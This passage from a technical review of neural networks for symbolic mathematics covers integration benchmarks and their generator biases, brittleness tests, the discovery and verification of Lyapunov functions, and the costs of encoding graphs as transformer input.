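Lample and Charton compared the network with commercial software on 500 backward-generated integrals. The network solved 98.4% with one guess and 99.6% with 50. Mathematica solved 84.0% within a limit of 30 seconds per problem, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. Raising Mathematica's limit to three minutes increased its score to only 84.6%. On 500 second-order differential equations, Mathematica solved 61.6%, while the network solved 40.8% with one guess and 81.0% with 50.

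### Accuracy across generators

Lample and Charton also tested networks on integrals from generators not used to train them. The table gives the percentage solved with 50 guesses per integral.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

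A network with 99.7% in-distribution accuracy failed on almost three quarters of the forward problems, including simple ones such as x⁵ sin x. A network trained only on forward data did poorly on backward problems.

Lample and Charton attribute this to length. Backward problems average 70 tokens and their integrals 21, while forward problems average 19 and their integrals 50. A network trained on backward data learns that integrating makes a formula shorter, which is usually wrong for forward data. The by-parts problems are about as short as the forward ones, which may be why the forward-trained network did well on them.

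Length may not be the whole explanation, because the sets also contain different kinds of function. SymPy could solve all the forward training problems but only 30% of the backward test set. The forward-trained network did solve some problems that SymPy could not, such as x²(tan² x + 1) + 2x tan x + 1, whose integral is x² tan x + x. No experiment varied length while keeping the kinds of function the same.

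Mixing the training sets fixed most of the problem, but every test set then came from a generator used in training. In *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) question whether mixing removes the bias or just teaches the network both sets of patterns. They propose a generator based on the Risch algorithm, which gives more control over the lengths of problems and answers. It writes a formula with unknown coefficients, then solves for the values that make it integrable. For example, (ax² + b)e^(x²) has an integral in terms of elementary functions only if a = 2b, and the integral is then bx e^(x²).

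### The comparison with Mathematica

Lample and Charton left forward problems out of the comparison because a computer algebra system had already solved all of them. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, objects that the backward set is also unrepresentative because it consists mostly of long problems with much shorter answers, which Mathematica's developers had little reason to prioritise. The by-parts set would have been a useful second test, since it contains short problems and needs no solver, but Lample and Charton did not report Mathematica's score on it.

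Mathematica can score much higher on other problems. In *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, Kubota and colleagues (2021) combined eight networks and solved 99.79% of their own test set, while Mathematica solved 98.30%.

Davis also points to problems that the generators almost never produce. The function sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)) looks difficult but always equals 1, so its integral is x. The backward generator could draw x as an answer, but it would write the problem as 1. Charton told Davis that the system did not simplify its inputs and could not have solved such problems. Davis acknowledges that this gap is easy to fill by simplifying the input first or by generating disguised versions of simple formulas. Yehuda and colleagues, by contrast, proved that the gaps they identified are unavoidable.

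A more serious limitation is that the network always gives an answer. A small change to a backward-generated problem almost always produces a function with no elementary integral (one made from the usual functions), and the training data contains no such examples. Mathematica would probably stop without an answer or run out of time, while the network would output a wrong formula. Checking the derivative can catch the error, but no program can decide in every case whether two formulas are equal, so the check depends on simplification software that specialists have developed over decades. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Method for Solving Differential and Functional Equations*, Panju and Ghodsi (2021) search for each solution separately, without generated training data. Their method gives an approximate formula when no exact one exists, but it misses many equations that Lample and Charton's network solves.

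Davis concludes that the network outperforms Mathematica on very complicated functions of one variable whose integrals are much smaller elementary formulas with only small integer constants. The results support this narrower claim well.

### Near-duplicates in the test set

A test problem may differ from a training problem only in its numbers. A later update of *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues, 2019) checks for this in Lample and Charton's data by replacing every number with the same token and ignoring signs. After that, only 75% of the backward test problems, 35% of the forward ones and 24% of the by-parts ones were absent from the training set.

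This overlap makes the reported accuracy less informative, but it cannot explain most of it. Suppose the same percentages apply to the 5,000 problems on which Lample and Charton measured accuracy, and that all of the network's first-guess errors were on problems without a near-duplicate. The network would still have solved about 98% of the problems without a near-duplicate in the backward set, 82% in the forward set and 87% in the by-parts set. Near-duplicates may also help less than expected, because the network often fails when only the numbers in a problem change.

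### Changed numbers, sums and longer problems

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the published network that Lample and Charton had trained on all three sets. They first tried textbook functions with random coefficients of up to 100. Over 99% of the positive integers in a sample of the training data fell within this range. The network's first answer was wrong for 28% of functions of the form k₁ cos(k₂x), 30% of the form k₁ exp(k₂x) and 45% of the form k₁x⁴². It integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it gave sin(83x)/17 instead of 17 sin(83x)/83.

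The network made no errors on k₁ ln(k₂x), whose integral is k₁x(ln(k₂x) − 1). This integral only requires copying the coefficients into a fixed pattern, while integrating the cosine requires dividing one by the other. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to copy coefficients but had not fully learned to divide them.

They next tested sums of functions that the network could integrate separately. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a network that had learned this rule would solve them all. The network's first guess was wrong for 15% of sums of two short problems from Lample and Charton's validation set, and for 79% of sums of four. For 52% of the sums of four, none of 50 guesses was right. The network also failed on 85% of sums of two powers that it could integrate separately, such as x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴. The exponents went up to 1,000, so unusually large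 numbers probably contributed to these failures.

Generalisation to larger problems was also limited. The model's first guess was wrong for 1.6% of problems with up to 15 operators, the range used in training. The error rate rose to 10.7% when the generator's limit was 20 operators, and to 59.2% when it was 35.

Welleck and colleagues wrote a program to search for failures they had not thought of. It repeatedly altered problems and kept those that the network got wrong, some of which were surprisingly simple. For example, the integral of −104 is −104x, but the network answered x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625.

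Welleck and colleagues found that beam search was usually not to blame when the network's first guess on a forward problem was wrong. In 91.6% of these cases, the network had given the reference answer a lower probability than its wrong guess, so a perfect search would not have helped. More guesses do reduce the failure rate, but they take longer to check. For 3,000 sums of powers, checking took about five minutes with one guess per problem and over two hours with 50.

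These tests show that the model did not learn a general method of integration, which was not apparent from its in-distribution accuracy. They do not establish whether a transformer of this size could represent such a method.

### Combining networks with exact algorithms

Some of these errors are avoidable because an ordinary program can add, divide and apply the sum rule perfectly. In *AlphaIntegrator*, Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024) let a transformer choose each step and a symbolic program carry it out. The transformer selects part of the expression, a rule and any settings the rule needs. For ∫x(4x + log x − 2) dx, it might choose the substitution y = log x, and the program would then rewrite the integral as ∫(y + 4e^y − 2)e^(2y) dy. The transformer takes the result as input and chooses again until no integral sign remains. A poor choice can lead to a dead end, but every permitted step is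 mathematically valid.

The training data came from SymPy's step-by-step solutions to random problems, extended using integration by parts, and contained 42.5 million steps. On 10,000 held-out problems, the system solved 87.3%, compared with 83.3% for SymPy's step-by-step solver. It explored an average of 12.9 expressions per solved problem, while SymPy explored 25.6.

Ünsal and colleagues describe this as generalising beyond the data generator. But all the held-out problems had known solutions, either from SymPy or from the by-parts extension. Many of the problems that SymPy couldn't solve probably came from the extension, and the network had trained on similar ones.

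The system was also less sensitive to changes in coefficients. It failed on none of the k₁ cos(k₂x) problems, compared with 20.7% for Lample and Charton's network, and on 14.1% of the k₁ tan(k₂x) problems, compared with 17.4%. The comparison may favor the new system, because its coefficients went up to 50, while the older network's figures match those Welleck and colleagues obtained with coefficients up to 100.

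Another approach is to leave the calculation to existing software and train a network to choose the algorithm. Maple has 13 integration methods and normally tries them in a fixed order until one works. The methods' answers are mathematically equivalent but can look very different. For ln(x⁴ + 1)/x, Maple's usual choice gives a long expression with complex numbers, while another method gives a single term. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, labelled a million generated problems by how compact each method's answer was. They trained networks to predict which methods would work and to rank them. A bad prediction can waste time or produce a clumsy answer, but it cannot make the answer wrong.

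Their best network chose an optimal method for almost 90% of new problems from the six generators used in training. On 13,040 problems from Maple's own test suite, which includes user queries and bug reports, it chose an optimal method for 73%. Its answer was within 10% of the smallest possible size for 80% of these test-suite problems, about 17 percentage points more than with Maple's fixed order. Of the problems on which it chose badly, 57% contained symbolic coefficients, such as the a in ax² + b, which were absent from the training data.

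This network used a transformer that encodes each token's position in the formula's tree, as a path of left and right branches, instead of its position in the prefix sequence. A disadvantage of prefix notation is that an operator can be far from its second operand. The tree version did modestly better than the sequence version in every comparison.

In *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) report that most research in this area between 2010 and 2025 aimed to guide exact algorithms rather than replace them. They credit Lample and Charton with starting the direct approach, but argue that most users of computer algebra want guaranteed exact answers, which a network alone cannot give. England also co-wrote the work on Maple, so the survey is not entirely independent of it.

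The survey also found no agreed benchmark for symbolic integration, although a collection of more than 72,000 problems exists for the rule-based integrator RUBI. General-purpose language models can now write out integrations step by step, but usually without a program to check each step. Ünsal and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini solved 65.5% of a sample of their problems. It often chose the right method but then made a sign or arithmetic error. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so this figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

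## Stability of dynamical systems and Lyapunov functions

Most systems of differential equations have no solution that can be written as a formula, so mathematicians study how the solutions behave instead. For example, an engineer may need to know whether a satellite nudged off its orbit will return to it or drift away. Charton, Hayat and Lample (2020), in *Learning Advanced Mathematical Computations from Examples*, trained transformers on questions of this kind that a standard calculation can answer. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, studied a harder version that has no known general method. Because they could not compute the answers for most systems, they chose answers first and built systems around them, and had to keep those answers from being obvious in the equations.

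### Local stability

A dynamical system dx/dt = f(x) specifies how fast each of n quantities changes, where x lists their current values and f gives their rates of change. At an equilibrium, all the rates are zero. The equilibrium is locally stable if solutions that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it.

The usual test for local stability uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of each rate with respect to each quantity. A small displacement v from the equilibrium changes at a rate of about Jv. If v is an eigenvector, meaning that J only multiplies it by a number λ (its eigenvalue), the displacement grows or shrinks like e^(λt). The equilibrium is therefore locally stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and unstable if any has a positive one. If the largest real part is zero, the test is inconclusive.

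Charton and colleagues illustrate this with two functions, f₁ = cos x₂ − 1 − sin x₁ and f₂ = x₁² − √(1 + x₂), at the point where x₁ and x₂ are both 0.1. Subtracting a constant from each function makes this point an equilibrium without changing the derivatives. The Jacobian there is approximately

`−0.995   −0.100`
`  0.200   −0.477`

The matrix has eigenvalues −0.953 and −0.519, so the equilibrium is locally stable. The paper gives −1.031 and −0.441, which result from reversing the sign of one off-diagonal entry. These are also negative, so the conclusion is the same.

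This calculation is fast, so forward generation works well and the gaps that Yehuda and colleagues proved for NP-hard problems do not arise. The researchers generated over 50 million examples for each task by drawing random functions and computing the labels with standard software. Stable systems become exponentially rarer as the number of equations grows, so they discarded unstable ones until half of the set was stable.

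A transformer with six layers and a width of 512 classified 96.4% of new systems correctly. Accuracy fell from 98.2% for systems of two equations to 94.1% for systems of five. In a second task, the network predicted controllability with 97.4% accuracy on a balanced test set. A system is controllable if adjusting a few control variables can steer it between any two states near the equilibrium.

The standard test for controllability also uses matrices: A, which contains the derivatives with respect to the system's own variables, and B, which contains those with respect to the controls. The system is locally controllable if the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, span all n dimensions. In one of the paper's examples, B is (0.27, 0), so the control acts directly on only the first variable. But AB is (0.40, −0.17), so the control reaches the second variable through the first, and the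 system is controllable.

### What the baseline rules out

Charton and colleagues compared the transformer with fastText, a text classifier that uses only the frequencies of sequences of one to five tokens. FastText scored 60.6% on stability and 70.5% on controllability, where guessing would give 50%. The labels are therefore not easy to predict from the choice of operators, the number of equations or short sequences that the generator produces more often for one label.

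The fastText baseline can't rule out shortcuts that combine information from distant parts of the input. For example, the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so a positive sum proves that the system is unstable. A network could classify many systems correctly by estimating these n entries and ignoring the other n² − n.

Charton and colleagues think the networks most likely learned shortcuts. Giving the network the Jacobian as an intermediate result during training did not improve its accuracy, although one might expect it to if the network were following the standard method. Even a transformer with one layer and a width of 64 reached 81.0% on controllability.

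The stability network was also tested on ten modified versions of the generator. Removing trigonometric functions reduced accuracy only to 95.7%, as did raising the share of numbers among the leaves from 30% to 70%. Longer expressions reduced accuracy to 89.5%, and the longest to 79.3%. On the longest, the network still classified 93.3% of two-equation systems correctly, but only 58.2% of five-equation systems. On systems with six equations, one more than in training, its accuracy was 78.7%.

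These results show that the network had not merely memorised the mix of symbols in the training distribution. But every test set consisted of random formulas generated by a version of the same program, and none was designed so that a particular shortcut, such as the diagonal rule, would fail.

Another task was to find a feedback matrix, which specifies how to adjust the controls in response to a displacement so that the equilibrium becomes stable. Only 15.8% of the network's matrices matched the reference answer to within 10% in every entry, but 66.5% stabilised the system. Many different matrices can work, so comparing answers with a reference would have missed most of the network's successes. A system can also have many Lyapunov functions, so comparing those with a reference would miss correct answers too.

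### Lyapunov functions

Local stability concerns only small displacements. To prove that a system is stable under large ones too, mathematicians look for a function V that acts like the height of a landscape on which solutions never move uphill. With the equilibrium at the origin, V is a global Lyapunov function if it meets three conditions:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- V(x) grows without limit as x moves away from the origin in any direction.
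- ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 everywhere, where ∇V is the gradient, the list of V's partial derivatives.

By the chain rule, the product in the third condition is the rate at which V changes along a solution. A solution that starts where V equals c therefore stays in the region where V is at most c. This region is bounded, and it shrinks to the origin as c approaches zero. Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that such a function guarantees stability. If the rate is strictly negative away from the origin, every solution also converges to the origin.

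Consider the system dx/dt = 2y², dy/dt = −10y. The eigenvalues of its Jacobian at the origin are 0 and −10, so the local test is inconclusive. One of the networks trained by Alfarano and colleagues proposed

V = 10x² + 2xy² + 3y⁴ + 6y².

The function V(x, y) = 9x² + (x + y²)² + 2y⁴ + 6y² is positive everywhere except at the origin. Along solutions of the system x′ = 2y², y′ = −10y, its rate of change is (20x + 2y²)(2y²) + (4xy + 12y³ + 12y)(−10y). The terms containing x cancel, leaving −116y⁴ − 120y², which is never positive. Checking this function takes a few lines of algebra, but nobody knows a general method for finding a Lyapunov function.

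The standard software for polynomial systems, SOSTOOLS, searches for a polynomial V such that V and −∇V · f are both sums of squares, and therefore never negative. The search requires much more computation as systems grow. It also fails on some stable systems, because not every stable polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function.

Alfarano and colleagues used a similar solver to generate some data forwards. They drew random polynomial systems with two or three equations and kept those the solver could handle. Producing 100,000 systems took 4,620 processor-hours, or nearly three minutes each. Their backward generator made a million polynomial systems with two to five equations in 210 hours, or less than a second each.

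### Building a system around its Lyapunov function

The backward generator starts with V and constructs rates of change that never increase it. The steps are easiest to follow with a simple choice, V = x² + 2y²:

1. Draw V at random. The generator adds a part that is certain to have its only minimum at the origin to a part that is never negative.
2. Take the negative gradient, here (−2x, −4y). This is the direction in which V falls fastest.
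3. Multiply each coordinate by the square of a random function. Using 1 and y as the functions gives (−2x, −4y³). Squares are never negative, so neither coordinate can now make V increase.
4. Add a component orthogonal to the gradient, which moves a solution along the contours of V without changing its height. The gradient is (2x, 4y), so (4y, −2x) is orthogonal to it. Multiplying this by a random function, such as x, gives (4xy, −2x²).
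5. Expand and simplify. The result is dx/dt = −2x + 4xy and dy/dt = −2x² − 4y³.

Along solutions of this system, V changes at the rate −4x² − 16y⁴, so it is a valid Lyapunov function.

Stopping after the second step would also produce a stable system, but a much easier problem. Given dx/dt = −2x and dy/dt = −4y, a network could recover V by reversing the signs and integrating, which gives x² and 2y². It would be learning integration, which Lample and Charton had already taught a transformer. In the finished system, the same procedure applied to the first equation gives x² − 2x²y, which is not part of V.

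The generator can also leak the answer in less obvious ways. Scaling the orthogonal vectors to length one in the fourth step would put the factor 1/√(4x² + 16y²) into the equations. This factor usually survives simplification, so a network could use it to find the length of the gradient and work back to V. Alfarano and colleagues therefore leave the vectors unscaled. They also keep the functions in the third step to low degrees, because squaring doubles the degrees and the highest powers would otherwise show which terms came from the gradient.

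Making several systems from each V also helped. The network solved 58% of the solver-generated Lyapunov problems with one system per function, 73% with five, and 68% with 100. The décline at 100 was probably because the training set contained too few different functions.

### Adding a few solver-made examples

The main network had eight layers and a width of 640, and used the same prefix notation as Lample and Charton's. On new polynomial systems from the backward generator, its first guess was correct 99% of the time. With 50 guesses, it solved 73% of the systems generated with the solver. This drop is much smaller than the one Lample and Charton found in symbolic integration.

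Alfarano and colleagues argue that a network that had only learned to undo the generator's steps would have scored close to zero on the solver's systems. This inference is reasonable, but the two sets have a lot in common, since both contain polynomial systems whose Lyapunov functions are sums of squares. The solver's systems also have no more than three equations.

The network did worse on barrier functions, which must satisfy V(x) ≥ 0 but may be zero away from the origin. Researchers use them to show that solutions cannot cross from one region into another. It solved only 35% of the solver-generated barrier problems. Adding 30 such examples to the million in its training set raised this to 61%, and adding 300 raised it to 89%. Its accuracy on solver-generated Lyapunov problems also rose, from 73% to 83%. At the solver's average speed, producing 300 examples takes about ten processor-hours.

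The kind of example mattered more than the number. Adding 1,000 solver-made Lyapunov examples instead raised accuracy to 83% on Lyapunov problems but only to 37% on barrier problems. The 300 examples may have taught the network which kinds of answer are likely for systems unlike those from the backward generator. It seems unlikely that so few examples could teach it a new mathematical technique.

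### Random systems

For a harder test, Alfarano and colleagues generated random systems without checking whether they had a Lyapunov function, and removed only those that the Jacobian showed to be unstable. They compared their networks with findlyap, their own Python version of the search in SOSTOOLS, and with three tools that train a separate small network for each system. LyzNet was the best of those three. The table gives the percentage of systems solved.

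| Method | Polynomial, 2–3 equations | Polynomial, 2–5 equations | Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| findlyap | 1.1 | 0.7 | – |
| LyzNet | 4.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Transformer, solver-made barrier data only | 11.7 | 8.0 | – |
| Transformer, backward polynomial data and 300 barrier examples | 11.8 | 10.1 | – |
| Transformer, all backward data and 300 barrier examples | 11.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 |

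The solved systems were new, so their Lyapunov functions are too. In a separate test, a network trained on non-polynomial data found the Lyapunov function ln(1 + 5x²) + y² for the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y. Mathematicians proved in 2011 that this system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

Much of the success on random systems came from the solver-made examples. The network trained only on barrier data did almost as well as the mixed one on systems with up to three equations. A smaller transformer trained only on backward data solved just 1.6% of the systems with up to five equations. Adding barrier examples amounting to 0.1% of the training set raised this to 6.4%. The backward data seems to have helped most on systems of four and five equations, for which there were no solver-made examples.

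A score of 10.1% is better than it looks, because many of the systems probably have no Lyapunov function. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, also generated random polynomial systems and removed those with an unstable Jacobian. Taking less than a second per system, they proved that between 23% and 61% of the rest, depending on size and degree, were not globally asymptotically stable. In such systems, some solutions fail to converge to the origin. Their figures give only a rough idea of the highest possible score, because their generator was different and a system can have a Lyapunov function in the weaker sense without being globally asymptotically stable.

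The comparison with existing tools is less reliable. LyzNet and the two similar tools were designed to find functions that work near the equilibrium, and findlyap is a poor substitute for SOSTOOLS. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) gave every method five minutes per system. Of 400 polynomial systems, SOSTOOLS solved 174, findlyap 92 and the transformer 81. But the transformer solved 60 of 200 non-polynomial systems, which SOSTOOLS cannot handle.

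Fu and colleagues generated systems with the 2024 procedure, but required the Lyapunov functions to work only on a bounded region. The success rate of findlyap was more than 20 times higher than in the original comparison, so the two tests can't be equivalent. Still, the retest casts doubt on the claim that the transformer greatly outperforms sum-of-squares methods on polynomial systems.

### Right terms, wrong numbers

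Fu and colleagues also kept the terms in the transformer's answers but recalculated the coefficients. For example, they would rewrite 10x² + 2xy² + 3y⁴ + 6y² as ax² + bxy² + cy⁴ + dy² and look for suitable values of a, b, c and d. Both V and its rate of change depend linearly on these coefficients, so an ordinary optimisation program can search for them efficiently. This raised the number of systems solved from 141 to 263 out of 600. The transformer had often chosen suitable terms but made numerical mistakes, much as Lample and Charton's network did when it had to divide one coefficient by another.

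In SLyM, the system that Fu and colleagues built, a small language model proposes the terms of a Lyapunov function, a program fits the coefficients, and a search modifies the proposals if none works. After fine-tuning on 30,000 solved systems, some from the 2024 data, and on 820 answers found by the search, SLyM solved 326 of the 600 systems. On 109 systems from the control literature, it solved 92, compared with 68 for SOSTOOLS and 41 for the transformer.

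### The comparison with students

Alfarano and colleagues also gave 75 problems to 25 first-year master's students who were taking a course on the subject. Each student had 30 minutes for three problems. Together they solved seven of the 75 (9.33%), while the network solved 84% of the 1,500 problems from which the 75 were drawn.

This is weak evidence of how the network compares with experts. The students were beginners with about ten minutes per problem, while the network had 50 guesses and a program to pick out a correct one. The problems also favoured automatic methods, since SOSTOOLS could solve all of them.

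### What the verifier guarantees

A stable system can have infinitely many Lyapunov functions, so a verifier has to check the three conditions directly. For polynomial systems, the verifier tries to write −∇V · f as a sum of squares, and does the same for V minus a small positive polynomial. If it succeeds, the conditions hold everywhere, barring rounding errors in the solver.

For non-polynomial systems, Alfarano and colleagues first searched numerically for points that violate the conditions. Finding none is good evidence but not a proof. They also used dReal, a solver that can prove the inequalities by bounding the functions' values over whole regions, but only within a chosen ball around the origin. Under this stricter check, the share of systems counted as solved fell from 12.7% to 8.3%. Most of dReal's failures were timeouts, so the lower figure probably excludes some correct functions.

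The sum-of-squares verifier can also run out of time. With a ten-minute limit, it failed to confirm 10.4% of a set of functions known to be correct, and the researchers counted these cases as errors. A wrong guess wastes only computing time, because the verifier can reject it. But if every guess fails, the user learns nothing about whether the system is stable.

Verified answers can also serve as training data. Adding 1,000 of the network's own correct answers on random systems raised its score on new random systems with up to five equations from 9.6% to 11.9%. Adding 5,000 brought no further gain and reduced accuracy on the solver-generated Lyapunov problems from 84% to 72%.

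Later work has tried to make the checks stricter and faster. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose functions that prove stability or safety, and sent conditions that solvers such as dReal could not settle to the proof checker Lean. The system verified answers to 81 of 105 problems, including 22 that the solvers alone had left unresolved. Most of the problems came from published work, so the language model may have seen some of the answers in training. *Neural Sum-of-Squares* (Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on over 100 million generated polynomials to predict which terms a sum-of-squares proof needs. This makes the solver's task much smaller, and a fallback procedure keeps the result correct when a prediction is bad.

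### Larger systems

Alfarano and colleagues studied polynomial systems with at most five equations and tested random non-polynomial ones with at most three. They expected larger networks to handle larger systems but did not test this. In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) found Lyapunov functions for systems with up to ten dimensions without a generated training set. They trained a new transformer for each system by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for functions that came closer to meeting the Lyapunov conditions. These functions prove only local stability. The network of Alfarano and colleagues does not need retraining for each system, and takes an average of 14 seconds to produce and check 50 guesses.

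## Writing a graph as network input, and how large it can be

Prefix notation turns a formula into exactly one sequence, because a formula has a root and a left-to-right order. A graph has neither, so researchers must choose how to write it down. Their choice affects how much computation training takes and how much the network must learn about graphs in general before it can solve problems on them.

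### Five ways to write a graph

The six-node graph with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–5 and 4–6 illustrates the options. Its adjacency matrix has 36 entries, but the part above the diagonal contains all the information. Written row by row, that part is

`10000 1000 010 01 0`

This flattened matrix has n(n−1)/2 entries, here 15, and each can be a token. The network has to learn which pair of nodes each position stands for. Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues used this format in *PatternBoost* (2024) to train transformers that propose graphs for open mathematical problems. They warn that writing the entries diagonal by diagonal instead can change performance, and that nobody knows in advance which order will work best.

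A second option is to make each row of the matrix a single token, so that node 1 becomes the vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The input is then n tokens long, and each token contains n numbers. A vector much narrower than the row cannot hold every possible row, so the network's width has to grow with n. Ye and colleagues made their networks wider than the number of nodes for this type of input. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025; not the Yehuda group) trained one-layer transformers to count four-node cycles in graphs of 50 to 400 nodes. The width needed to fit the training data grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. The row format also fixes the maximum graph size, since a network built for rows of 20 numbers cannot accept rows of 21.

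An edge list gives the two ends of each edge, as in Sanford and Fatemi's scheme. With a separator after each pair, it takes about 3m tokens for m edges. It is shorter than the flattened matrix if fewer than a third of the possible edges are present. To follow the path 1–2–3, the network has to match the two places where node 2 appears. An adjacency list makes this easier because each node is followed by all its neighbours, although every edge then appears twice.

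Language models usually receive the graph as text, in sentences such as "Node 1 is connected to node 2" or as bracketed pairs of nodes. *GRIP* (2025) gives the minimum length in tokens as n·tₙ + n·d·tₑ, where n is the number of nodes, d is the number of edges per node, and tₙ and tₑ are the tokens needed to describe one node and one edge. Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026), in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, measured these lengths on graphs with about two edges per node. Each edge took 10 to 13 tokens, because brackets, commas and the digits of long node numbers also use tokens.

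A graph neural network needs no sequence. Its input is a vector for each node and the list of edges along which messages travel.

The table compares input sizes for sparse graphs with two edges per node. The numbers in the text are measured averages for graphs with slightly more edges.

| Encoding | Size | 20 nodes | 100 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened matrix | n(n−1)/2 tokens | 190 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
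| One token per row | n tokens of width n | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Edge list | 3m tokens | 120 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Text | n·tₙ + m·tₑ tokens | – | 2,804 | 31,056 |
| Graph neural network | n nodes, m edges | 20 and 40 | 100 and 200 | 1,000 and 2,000 |

### The cost of attention

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the input length. Each attention computation requires 36,100 scores for a flattened 20-node matrix and about 250 billion for a 1,000-node matrix. Storing the 250 billion scores at two bytes each would take 500 gigabytes. Software can avoid storing all the scores at once, but it still has to compute them.

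In this format, attention over a 1,000-node graph takes about seven million times as much computation as attention over a 20-node graph, so a researcher who needs millions of training examples has to keep the graphs small. With a sparse edge list, the ratio is only 2,500.

Doubling the number of nodes, n, multiplies the computation for attention by about 16 when the input is a flattened adjacency matrix. The factor is about 8 when each row of the matrix is a token and the token width also doubles, and 4 for the edge list of a sparse graph. The edge list loses this advantage on dense graphs because, as Yehudai and colleagues point out, its length grows as n² and the computation for attention as n⁴. The computation in each layer of a graph neural network grows only with n + m, where m is the number of edges, but distant nodes need many layers to exchange information.

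### Merging tokens

Byte-pair encoding can shorten the input by repeatedly replacing the most common pair of adjacent tokens with a new token. In PatternBoost's example problem, Charton and colleagues used it to build a vocabulary of 100 tokens, one of which stands for the string 0010000. The longest encoding of a 20-node graph was then 72 tokens.

In *Graph Tokenization for Bridging Graphs and Transformers*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote each molecule as a walk that covers every bond, then merged common sequences of atoms and bonds into single tokens. This cut the sequences to about a tenth of their length and made training on ZINC, a set of small molecules, about 2.5 times faster. The number of attention scores fell about a hundredfold, but the speedup was much smaller because other computations take most of the time when inputs are short.

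Merging also reduced the error on ZINC from 0.171 to 0.131. But when the researchers listed atoms in breadth-first order instead, merging lowered the score on a test of HIV inhibition from 81.2 to 72.3.

Molecules suit this method because the same groups of atoms recur. Random graphs have much less repetition. If each possible edge of a 1,000-node graph is present with probability one half, the graph contains 499,500 bits of information. A token from a vocabulary of 100 can carry at most 6.6 bits, so the input would still need at least 75,000 tokens on average.

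### Long outputs

A yes-or-no answer takes one token, but a path in an n-node graph can take n tokens, and a whole graph takes as many tokens to output as it would to input. Transformers usually write such answers one token at a time, and a single mistake can make the whole answer wrong. If each entry is correct with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, then the 190 entries above the diagonal of a 20-node adjacency matrix are all correct 83% of the time. For 100 nodes, there are 4,950 such entries, and they are all correct 0.7% of the time.

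A network can fail even to produce graphs in the right format. When Charton and colleagues used a small transformer to generate 100,000 new 20-node graphs, only 37,000 of the outputs had the required 190 entries. Merged tokens probably contributed, because they stand for strings of different lengths and the network has to learn those lengths from examples. The researchers suggest that a larger network, more data or longer training might have helped.

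### How many graphs there are

Each possible edge is either present or absent, so n numbered nodes allow 2^(n(n−1)/2) graphs. That is about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ for 20 nodes and 10¹⁴⁹⁰ for 100. For 1,000 nodes, the number has more than 150,000 digits. A training set of a billion different 20-node graphs would contain fewer than one in 10⁴⁸ of the possible ones. Most generators favour some graphs over others, but the number of likely graphs is still large. Ye and colleagues' generator typically produces 20-node graphs with about 15 edges, and there are roughly 7 × 10²¹ 20-node graphs with exactly 15 edges.

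A training set could contain every possible graph if the graphs are very small. There are about 35 trillion graphs on ten numbered nodes, but only about 12 million if graphs that differ only in their numbering count as one. For 20 nodes, the second count is about 6 × 10³⁸, which is too many to include.

A network that does well on new 20-node graphs must be using some rule, either a correct method or a shortcut, because it cannot have memorised the answers. When the training examples cover few of the possible graphs, they alone leave many rules possible. The network can still learn a correct method, since marking neighbours step by step works on any graph.

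### One graph, many descriptions

Renumbering a graph's nodes can change its matrix but not its paths or components. There are n! ways to number n nodes, which is 720 for six nodes and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. Symmetric graphs have fewer distinct matrices. The six-node graph has 180, because reversing the chain 1–2–3–5 or swapping nodes 4 and 6 leaves the edges the same. In an edge list, the four edges can also appear in 24 orders, and each can be written from either end. This gives 384 lists for each of the 180 matrices, or 69,120 in all.

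A graph neural network gives the same output for all these descriptions. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) write this property as f(PAPᵀ) = f(A), where A is the adjacency matrix and P is a matrix that renumbers the nodes. The property holds even before training, because message passing ignores the order of a node's neighbours.

The drawback of this symmetry is that a message-passing network cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if all nodes start with the same vector. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours and receives the same messages. Giving each node a random starting vector lets the network tell the two graphs apart. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues do this several times and average the results, so that the random values do not favour any particular numbering.

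A transformer has to learn that a graph's node numbering is irrelevant. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, trained a small transformer to count edges in graphs written in one fixed order. It was 100% accurate on that format but only 85% accurate when they renumbered the nodes and reordered the edges at random. An identical network trained on graphs rewritten at random in this way gave consistent answers.

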